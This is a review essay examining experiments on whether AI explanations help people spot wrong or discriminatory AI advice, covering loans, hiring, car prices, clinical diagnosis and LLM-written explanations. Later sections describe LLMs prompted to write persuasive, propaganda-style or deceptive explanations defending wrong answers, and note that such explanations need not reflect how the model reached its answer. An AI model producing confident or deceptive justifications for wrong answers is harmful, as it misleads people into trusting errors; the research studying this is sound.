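Nobody outside the platform knows which of its refusals were wrong. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, avoided this problem by building wrongful refusals into the experiment. In June 2020, 800 members of a consumer panel imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One hundred people read each of the scenario's eight versions.

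To make them, John-Mathews trained models on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. One of the records belonged to a woman whom a model refused but would have accepted as a man. Participants imagined having her characteristics. In four versions the model used gender, and in the other four it did not. Within each set of four, one group got no explanation, and the other three got one of these:

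- a points table, listing how many points each characteristic earned and the total needed for a loan;
- Shapley values, shown as a bar chart;
- two counterfactual explanations, one about the size of the loan and one about its length.

John-Mathews calls an explanation's ability to expose a wrong its "denunciatory power". An explanation has this power if people react worse to a refusal by the sexist model than to one by the model without gender when both come with the same kind of explanation. The reactions were ratings of fairness and trust, critical remarks in an open comment box, and the wish to contest the decision. This measure resembles the acceptance gap but uses objections instead of acceptance. The two are only roughly comparable, because a refusal by the model without gender may have been wrong.

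| Explanation | Critical comments, sexist model | Critical comments, other model | Wished to contest, sexist model | Wished to contest, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | not reported | 58% | not reported |
| Points table | 51% | 35% | 55% | 39% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% | 66% | 43% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 37% | 20% |

When the model was sexist, counterfactual explanations cut critical comments from 55% to 38% compared with no explanation (*p* = 0.016). People given counterfactuals were also less likely to want to contest the decision (37% versus 58%), though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.1). However, they rated the decision no fairer than people given no explanation did. Shapley values had no detectable effect on critical comments or the wish to contest.

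The reason is that John-Mathews's counterfactuals covered only features an applicant could change, so gender never appeared in them, and their wording was the same for both models. The chart and the points table included gender when the model used it. Huang and Grote explain that a person who wants to succeed next time needs to know about features that can change, while a person who wants a past decision overturned needs to know about features the bank had no right to use, such as gender or race, which people mostly cannot change. One counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. Freiesleben and colleagues also find that counterfactuals, among other common methods, have limited value for contesting decisions.

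Participants had another clue, since everyone read a list of the information the algorithm used before any explanation, and for the sexist model this list included "Gender: Female". Both the people who got counterfactuals and those who got no explanation could have objected to that. The counterfactuals may have directed readers' attention to the size and length of the loan. According to one odd counterfactual, the bank would have approved the application if the applicant had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000, at least twice as much as she wanted.

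If 100 people in each group had answered the question about contesting, a drop from 58% to 37% would give a *p* of about 0.002, not the reported 0.1. The reported value fits groups of about 30, so perhaps only some participants answered. The result for comments fits groups of about 100, but it is one of twelve comparisons between an explanation and no explanation, so its *p* of 0.016 is not strong evidence.

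The data also don't settle whether counterfactuals hide sexism in particular or make people quieter about refusals in general. Critical comments suggest that they hide sexism. With the points table, these comments were 16 points more common for the sexist model than for the other one, but with counterfactuals they were about equally common for both. The wish to contest suggests a general effect instead, because it was 17 points higher for the sexist model with counterfactuals, about the same difference as with the points table.

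Overall, 46% of participants criticised the decision in their comments. The figure for those who got no explanation from the non-sexist model is missing, but it would be about 51% if the eight groups were equal in size. Counterfactual explanations would then have reduced criticism by about 12 percentage points for that model and 17 for the sexist one. Most of the effect would therefore be common to both models, with perhaps a small additional reduction for the sexist one.

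As printed in the paper's appendix, the points table for the sexist model shows the wrong total. It gives the applicant 201 points, below the 210 needed for the loan, but the points listed for her characteristics add up to 243, enough to get it. The 201 belongs to the other version of the table, which leaves out gender. If participants saw this text, they had proof that the bank had broken its own rule, yet they were no more likely to want to contest the decision than people who got no explanation. It's also unclear whether those who did object were reacting to the wrong total or to women getting 37 points and men 39.

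John-Mathews also compared participants by education, leaving out those who got counterfactuals. Among people with higher education, 62% criticised the sexist model's refusal and 46% criticised the other model's. Among people without it, the figures were 40% and 31%. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and John-Mathews concludes that explanations expose wrongs mainly to the better educated, which could deepen existing inequalities. But in groups of this size, a gap of 16 points is not clearly larger than one of 9. The conclusion has more support from the wish to contest, which was 31 points higher for the sexist model among the better educated and 4 points higher among the rest, although again few people may have answered.

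### When the reason itself is sexist

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) gives evidence against the idea that people stayed quiet in John-Mathews's experiment because they didn't much mind a sexist algorithm. In its first study, 209 people judged a hiring decision in which a technology company's AI system had turned down Taylor, a junior software developer. One group got no reason, a second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman.

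The third group rated the decision as much less fair than the other two groups did. Group differences accounted for about a third of the variation in fairness ratings, which is a very large effect for an experiment of this kind. The sexist reason also made people blame the company and the system's developer more, but it did not make them blame the AI system more.

The ordinary reason had no detectable effect on how much people blamed anyone. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any reason will calm people down, because with about 70 people in each group, Lima and colleagues could reliably detect only medium-sized differences. They would almost certainly have missed one as small as the drop in complaints on the e-commerce platform. In a second study, 406 people answered questions about a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. Again, a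 sexist reason increased blame on the developer, but merely giving a reason did not.

Participants in these studies judged decisions about someone else. They were also given a reason that no sensible employer would give, because the researchers note that admitting to it would be illegal in the United States and many other places. Lima and colleagues add that most known cases of discrimination by algorithms are indirect, where the system never uses gender itself but relies on other data that differ between men and women. In such cases, even a complete and accurate list of the factors used need not mention gender.

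Their studies also had no group that got a harmless reason for a sexist decision, as John-Mathews's participants who got counterfactuals did. Together, the two experiments suggest that people object to discrimination when the stated reason is discriminatory, but are less likely to object when they have to infer it from a list of inputs and the explanation is about something else.

### Would companies choose the explanations that hide wrongs?

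John-Mathews thinks companies will drift towards such explanations even if nobody intends to deceive. Researchers find it hard to define a good explanation in the abstract, because what works depends on the reader and the situation. So they increasingly test several on users and keep the one that scores best on some target, such as satisfaction or trust. John-Mathews calls this the "empirical turn". A company would rather not have people complain about its algorithm, so it will favour explanations that draw fewer complaints. An explanation that exposes a wrong gives people something to complain about, so testing on users will tend to eliminate it.

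Huang and Grote worry about a deliberate version, "explanation hacking", in which a decision-maker picks from the many true counterfactuals those that serve its own interests. They note that an institution may lose trust or face legal claims if an applicant finds the error. John-Mathews's argument applies even without such planning, if a company measures how customers react but not whether they noticed a mistake.

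The e-commerce experiment fits this description. A company and the researchers tried a new sentence on real customers and judged it by complaints, resolution times and completed purchases, which all looked good or at least no worse. None of these measures would have shown whether the sentence discouraged justified complaints. The black-box wording would fail on these measures, although it may be the most candid of the three texts.

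John-Mathews's data give the argument mixed support, however. The paper infers what a company would choose from reactions to the sexist model, but a company would test explanations on whatever refusals it had, rather than choosing ones it knew to be sexist. When the model ignored gender, the points table drew the fewest critical comments, at 35%, compared with 39% for counterfactuals and 44% for Shapley values. A company that counted comments on such refusals would have picked the points table, which also had the widest gap in comments between the two models.

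If the company tested on a mixture of refusals, counterfactuals would draw the fewest comments only if the sexist model made at least about a quarter of the refusals. That threshold is uncertain, because the points table's lead is small enough to be due to chance. If the company measured the wish to contest instead, it would pick counterfactuals in every case, since only 20% of people who got them wanted to contest the non-sexist refusal, about half the share for either alternative. A bank may well care more about formal challenges than about critical comments.

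Other pressures could work against the selection of soothing explanations. A discrimination claim that surfaces years later may cost far more than a few hundred complaints now, so a prudent bank might want to hear about the problem early. The perception test showed that customers also prefer to know how a decision was made when they can try again. But this second pressure favours information about things people can change, the same kind of information that left gender out.

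### One explanation or several

The selection argument also assumes that the style of an explanation affects reactions enough for a company to notice. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that this depends on whether people see more than one style. They wrote fictional cases in which an automated system refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest car insurance, or froze a bank account. They used four styles of explanation:

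- input influence, which is a feature-importance explanation written out as text;
- sensitivity, which gives a counterfactual for each factor;
- case-based, which describes the most similar person in the system's past data;
- demographic, which gives statistics on outcomes for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases. Each person saw either one of four explanation styles throughout or no explanation. Style made little difference to whether people thought the process was fair or the outcome deserved. The exceptions were a borderline effect on the perceived fairness of loan decisions (*p* = 0.046) and a clearer effect on whether people thought the system had considered appropriate factors (*p* = 0.001). The reported tests appear to compare the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether an explanation was better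 than none.

In a second experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each using a different style of explanation. This time, style affected how participants judged the process and the factors used for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether they thought the outcome was deserved. Case-based explanations consistently did worse than sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one style stop noticing it and focus on the facts of the case.

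Interviews with 19 people help explain the difference between those two styles. Some objected to judging a person by what a similar customer had done, since that customer might have had other troubles. At least one participant thought sensitivity explanations were a considerate way to refuse someone, saying it was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". John-Mathews's counterfactuals also offered alternatives, which may be why fewer people criticised the refusals that came with them.

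Binns and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.36) between people's feeling that they understood a decision process and their belief that the person affected deserved the outcome. They had not expected this, because someone who understands a process well may see what is wrong with it. They didn't vary whether the decisions were right, so people may have recognised good reasons. The correlation could also mean that feeling you understand a decision makes a refusal seem deserved, or that people who already agree with a decision are readier to say they understand it.

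A refused applicant usually gets one letter from one lender, which is closer to the first experiment. On that evidence, the style of explanation would hardly change how a single applicant reacts. But a company can compare the styles itself by sending different versions to different people and looking at the totals. A difference too small to detect with 65 people per style may be clear across thousands of refusals.

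## Do explanations help people who work with AI advice notice when it is wrong?

A recruiter who gets a score from an AI system can overrule it, while a refused customer can at most object. But the recruiter first has to notice that the score is wrong, and an explanation might help by showing which facts the system misjudged. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested charts that should have made such errors easy to see. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't see them.

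### Six applicants for a clerk's job

In the experiment, 218 German-speaking adults rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before rating each applicant, they saw the job advertisement, a CV and a score on the same scale, supposedly from an algorithm. Three of the scores were right and three were 40 points too low, so an applicant who deserved a 60 got a 20.

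Half of the participants also saw a bar chart with each score, showing how far work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English had each pushed the score up or down. When the score was wrong, the researchers had shifted the bars downward too. One applicant had an above-average grade, fluent English and two years of experience, but the chart had a long negative bar for the grade and a shorter one for English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong. The charts were faithful in the sense that they matched the faulty scores.

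Hunsicker and colleagues measured how far each rating was from the algorithm's score. Someone who judged perfectly would be 0 points away when the algorithm was right and 40 points away when it was wrong. On average, people were 14.7 points away when it was right and 26.9 when it was wrong. So people noticed the errors, and if nearly everyone adjusted upward, they corrected about two-thirds of the mistake.

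The difference between those two distances works much like the acceptance gap, because it is larger when people are better at telling wrong scores from right ones. It averaged 12.3 points. The paper gives the averages with and without charts only as a graph, but its test statistics allow an estimate of how much the charts changed the difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, the change was

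2 × 12.29 × √(7.40 / 239.35) ≈ 4.3 points

Here 239.35 is the *F* statistic for whether the score was right, and 7.40 is the *F* statistic for whether the charts altered that effect. The difference between right and wrong scores was therefore about 14.5 points without charts and 10 with them. The charts had no detectable effect when the scores were right, so nearly all of the change came from the wrong scores. People moved roughly 29 points away from a wrong score without a chart and 25 with one.

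Four points could decide a close contest between two applicants. But the wrong score distorted ratings more than the chart did, since even people without charts gave ratings about 11 points too low.

People with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for people without charts. Like the pupils on the mathematics website, they went along with the system more without reporting more trust in it, and they did not think it more competent. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the presence of a chart as a sign of a good system, or that feeling they understood was enough to persuade them. A third possibility is that people who weren't sure what the job required treated the bars as further evidence about the applicant. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

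The result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that charts would make wrong scores more surprising and so easier to reject. They saw no sign of this, and found the harmful effect only in an exploratory analysis. They also changed their model while writing the paper. Their preregistered model had the accuracy of the scores affecting trust through how competent the algorithm seemed, which they replaced with expectation violation, or how much a score surprised people. This change matters more for their account of trust than for the effect of the charts, and their preregistration did mention that explanations might persuade people without informing them. The paper reports *p* < .001 for the interaction, but an *F* of 7.40 in a study of this size corresponds to about .007.

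The right answers came from six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology. They rated twelve applications, and the researchers kept the six with middling ratings on which the students agreed most. The applicants were fictitious, so the ratings can't be checked against job performance. The scores meant to be wrong were off by 40 points, which is enough that they almost certainly were wrong. However, some of the 14.7-point distance from the students' scores may reflect reasonable disagreement with them.

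About 40% of the participants said they had experience as recruiters, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for this. The errors were probably easier to notice than most real ones, because all three came in a row and in the same direction. Hunsicker and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Cecil and colleagues, again on choosing applicants, in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect advice.

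### The price of a used car

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data, lets us calculate the acceptance gap directly. 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, a list of specifications and the verdict of the language model GPT-5.1, and half of them also read the model's explanation. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model's verdict was right for exactly 75% of them.

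The researchers also varied which verdicts participants saw. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw one based on the photographs alone and another based on the specifications alone.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
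| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |

The first two rows divide the participants by whether they got explanations, and the last two divide the same people by whether they saw the separate verdicts.

Explanations clearly made people follow right advice more often (*p* = 0.007). They also seemed to make people follow wrong advice more often, and the paper concludes that explanations raised agreement whether or not the model was right. This is much weaker evidence of harm than the similar result with the job applicants, because only a quarter of the judgments, about 480 in each group, involved wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval includes both a drop in correct overrides from 40% to about 32% and a rise to about 44%.

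The acceptance gap was slightly wider with explanations than without. That difference could also easily be due to chance, since a test of whether explanations affected right and wrong advice differently gave a *p* of 0.40. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations made people a little better at spotting errors, a little worse, or neither.

The evidence that the separate verdicts did harm is stronger. People who saw them correctly overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who saw only the overall verdict (*p* = 0.040). The whole effect came from cars where the photographs and the specifications had led to the same verdict. For those cars, people who saw the separate verdicts followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (75.0%, compared with 62.5%). They seem to have treated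 the agreement as confirmation, although both separate verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had arranged for the overall verdict to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. When the separate verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference to what people did.

In this task, agreeing with the model more often mostly helped. Participants were right about 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw, and would have reached 75% by always following the model. They rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. The same increase in agreement would have made people less accurate if they could judge cars better than the model. Participants were paid a fixed amount, so they had no financial reason to look hard for errors.

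### Changing an answer

In both experiments, people saw the advice before they answered, so nobody can tell whose mind it changed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, whose group also ran the Eurovision experiment, avoided this in a larger study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). People predicted whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out, based on each student's grades, credits, family background and debts. They answered once before seeing the AI's suggestion and again afterward. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

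The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw how much each piece of information had contributed to it, through coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written description. When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched 42.9% of the time.

People switched far more often with text or bar charts than with no explanation. Spillner and colleagues report that, among people with no experience of AI, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. For people with experience of AI, the same model implies that text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

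A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round than the other two versions, with a different AI. They chose the suggestions themselves in the first round but used a trained model in the second. The two AIs may have made mistakes on different students, so some of the extra switching could come from the cases rather than the explanations. Highlighting is the only kind of explanation tested in the same round as no explanation, and it had no clear effect on switching.

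More switching is useful only if people switch in the right cases. Across all four groups, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and they had been wrong, and 34% of the time when the AI was wrong and they had been right. This 14-point difference is a version of the acceptance gap that leaves out cases where people already agreed with the AI. Among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, the difference was only 4 points (77% when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong). Experienced people who read text explanations switched less often but more selectively (51% and 37%). With bar charts, experienced people switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

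Splitting the data this way leaves few cases in each part, and Spillner and colleagues report the rates only descriptively. Still, the rates suggest that an explanation can lead many people to change their minds without helping them judge when they should.

One reason may be that people hardly read the explanations. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the obviously wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This was a hard test, because the AI's suggestion in that case matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

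### Older results, and doctors

The worry about overreliance is a few years older than these studies. Researchers still cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, as the standard warning. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This contradicted the hope that explanations would help people and AI make up for each other's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported the same year that showing people how a model had reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice a large error, apparently because they studied the model's workings and paid less attention to the case.

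Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital clinicians on the kind of problem they face at work. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI gave an assessment in some cases, and about half of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the patient's X-ray the AI had relied on.

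Some of the AI models were systematically biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The images clearly showed this, so a clinician who saw it had good grounds to ignore the AI's diagnosis.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they had a standard model with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. This null result does not show that explanations lowered accuracy further, but it matters because the participants had medical training and the explanations pointed directly to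 the fault.

Later medical research has found little benefit from such images even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the images was not statistically significant. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how often the surgeons accepted the AI's mistakes. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

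### When the advice is unfair

Advice can also be wrong because it is based on something the decision-maker has no right to consider. An explanation that lists gender among the reasons for refusing a loan should make this obvious. It is less obvious if the system relies on a proxy for gender, such as attendance at a women's college.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, took real loans from Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other, and added an invented gender and university to each borrower. They then trained and compared two kinds of model that were biased against women. Some used gender directly, while others had no access to gender but penalised women's colleges.

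Each of the 350 participants judged whether ten borrowers would repay on time. The AI predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction for each borrower, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each piece of information had contributed to it.

When the model used gender, the charts helped people recognise the problem. People who saw the charts rated the model's fairness to men and women 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than people who did not. When the model used the university, the charts made no detectable difference to these ratings.

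The charts made people's own decisions less equal in both situations. Goyal and colleagues measured equality by dividing the approval rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The charts lowered this ratio by 0.13 when the model used gender and by 0.10 when it used the university. Approvals of women fell by 13 and 7 percentage points respectively, while approvals of men did not change significantly. People who could see that the model used gender rated it as less fair but followed it more closely in turning women down.

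Some participants' comments suggest how this happened. People who saw no chart judged the colleges by what they knew, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Some people who saw charts adopted the model's assessment, and one called a borrower's university good because it "is listed as a good one". In the second half of the experiment, after everyone had learned that the model favoured men, one participant still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

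That participant had a point, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders in the data so that 60% of the men and only 40% of the women repaid on time. Gender therefore helped to predict repayment, and people with charts made slightly more accurate predictions. A lender that counted only correct predictions would have judged the charts a success. But Goyal and colleagues note that American law forbids lenders to consider gender.

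Even with charts, people's decisions were more equal than the model's. In the second half, telling people about the model's bias also undid much of the charts' effect when the model used universities. But the decisions of people who had both the charts and this warning were no more equal than those of people who had neither.

An earlier experiment found a similar rise in unfairness in a different setting. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked people to act as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York. They analysed the answers of 459 participants. A bid succeeded if it at least matched the price the host had in mind, and participants earned more the further a successful bid was below the client's budget. Most participants saw an AI's prediction of the host's price. The AI had two versions, one strongly biased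 against Black hosts and one only slightly biased. Half of these participants also saw which features had raised or lowered the prediction.

With the strongly biased AI, the colours showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price. But across both versions of the AI, people with explanations favoured White hosts more than people without them did (*p* = 0.025). This comparison doesn't show whether the effect was confined to the strongly biased version.

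The effect was small. Among people who saw explanations, the typical bid to a Black host was 2.3% of the client's budget lower than the typical bid to a White host, compared with 1.1% among people who didn't. On a $200 budget, the extra gap is about $2.40. The AI's bias had a larger effect. People with the strongly biased version bid 8.2% of the budget less to Black hosts than to White hosts, compared with 0.4% for people with the other version. For two nearly identical listings, one from a Black host and one from a White host, the difference was 3.6% with explanations and zero without (*p* = 0.032).

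As in the loan experiment, the unfair pattern had some predictive value. In the real listings, Black hosts charged less than White hosts for similar places, so participants trying to guess the price had a financial reason to consider race. Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people justify the AI's bias as a hidden pattern in the data. But when participants later bid without the AI, those who had seen explanations were no more biased than the rest.

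Explanations do not always make people follow a biased system. Goyal and colleagues describe a study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl in which explanations that highlighted characteristics such as gender made the AI seem less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even where this made the outcome less fair. Here too, the explanations seem to have affected how often people followed the AI more than how well they judged when to follow it.

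### More agreement, seldom a wider gap

Experiments with a few hundred people can easily miss a small improvement, so it helps to pool their results in a meta-analysis. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites one that found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. A second meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

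An average effect of zero can result from opposite effects, because greater acceptance of right advice can cancel out greater acceptance of wrong advice. It can also obscure cases where explanations helped. Schemmer and colleagues found that feature-importance explanations made people more willing to adopt right advice without making them less willing to reject wrong advice, which widens the gap between how often people accept each. Hunsicker and colleagues cite two other studies in which explanations helped people detect wrong outputs, and they modeled their bar charts on one of them, by Wang and Yin.

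Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when people can use them to check the answer. This fits the loan experiment, where nothing in the chart showed that a college admitted only women. But their argument doesn't fully explain the recruiting experiment, where the applicant's real grade was in the CV on the same page as the chart.

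## Does a confident or persuasive explanation make a wrong answer more believable?

Careful readers could find a clue to the errors in the recruiting experiment's bar charts. A large language model such as ChatGPT could instead have written a paragraph defending the same bad score. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) needed explanations for both right and wrong answers to twelve factual questions, so they asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct. It gave a reason every time, and the texts resembled what it wrote when asked only the question. Such an explanation argues for the answer and need not be faithful to how the model produced it.

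An explanation's tone may not match the chance that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest two possible reasons. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, which would make the explanation sound confident even if the answer was close to a guess.

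An explanation may convince people because of its confident tone, its length, its smooth prose or its argument. Most experiments change several of these at once.

### Sounding sure and writing more

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a language model had answered a question correctly, based on its explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

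In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. The researchers scored them on how often they would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but the people scored only 59% or 60%. So the models held information about their likely errors that their explanations hardly conveyed.

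People also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range from doubtful to certain, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the explanations by telling the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to do so at length, briefly or without giving any reason. The versions without reasons had a median of nine words, and the long ones between 64 and 115, depending on the model. Each step up in stated confidence raised people's estimates, whichever model had written the text.

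Longer texts also raised the estimates. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they did not, and there was even stronger evidence that short explanations raised the estimates more than bare statements did. But the extra text did not help people judge more accurately. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

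This design comes close to isolating stated confidence, because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ only in that respect. However, the reported tests pool these bare statements with the longer texts, where the argument changed along with the tone. For example, one explanation written to sound unsure suggested that two carts might be moving in different directions after they had collided and stuck together.

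The effect of length is harder to separate from the effect of argument. A long explanation contains more reasoning than a short one, so people may have responded to the extra reasons rather than the length. Researchers could test this by padding some explanations with irrelevant sentences.

The researchers also looked at only the judgements where the tone happened to match the model's own probability. In these, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A loan officer in that position could ask for more documents, which these participants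 could not do.

### Persuasion on request

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of explanations while keeping their length roughly the same. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether people in old census records had a high income, and the other half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a class. Each participant judged 20 cases, seeing GPT-4o's prediction for each case first. Those predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

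A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in one of three styles. For the neutral style, the researchers asked it only to explain the prediction. For the other two, they asked for a persuasive style or a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". One explanation in the propaganda style described a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

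The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would rely on the AI more and decide less accurately as the explanations became more persuasive. Reliance did differ between the four groups (*p* = 0.03), but not in the predicted order. Only the neutral explanations clearly raised it above the level for predictions alone (*p* = 0.03), by a little under half a standard deviation, judging from the reported statistics. The increase for the persuasive style was borderline (*p* = 0.09), and reliance seemed to fall again with the propaganda style. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (*p* = 0.44), and neither did the match between people's accuracy and how confident they felt.

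The remaining findings are exploratory. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. The paper shows this in a graph but reports no statistical test, so further study is needed to establish whether the difference narrows.

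The unchanged accuracy says little about whether the explanations did harm. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often. Their accuracy then changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

With 80 people in each group making 20 decisions each, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of 2 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy.

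People also took longer to decide after reading the propaganda-style texts. In the two persuasive groups, 23% of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% in the other two groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

Perhaps the exaggeration put people off. The propaganda prompt also asked for fallacies, so the arguments may have become worse as the style became stronger, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which could have shown them how often the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but did not test them on people. Those explanations had a similar pattern of scores on automated measures of persuasive language.

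### Arguments for false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that defend a wrong verdict. In the published version, 589 Americans (a 2024 preprint gives a larger sample) each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw an AI's verdict on it and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers call a label or explanation deceptive if it presents a false headline as true or a true one as false.

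The paper's regression coefficients add up to these average ratings after the AI's verdict:

| AI verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong label. Compared with a correct label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved both ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, which was enough for people to believe the false headlines more than the true ones.

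The paper gives larger figures for the effect of adding an explanation: 0.32 (*p* = 0.009) for false headlines and −0.72 (*p* = 0.0001) for true ones. These are interaction terms, which compare the effect of an explanation in one condition with its effect in another. They are good evidence that explanations worked differently with wrong labels than with correct ones, but they overstate how much beliefs changed.

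Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings 0.29 to 0.40 points more after reading the deceptive ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the wording of the explanations may not have caused the difference. If people could already tell true headlines from false ones to some extent, wrong verdicts would have contradicted their first ratings more often than correct verdicts did, leaving those ratings more room to change. Length does not explain the difference, since the honest and deceptive texts did not differ detectably in word count, reading level or sentiment.

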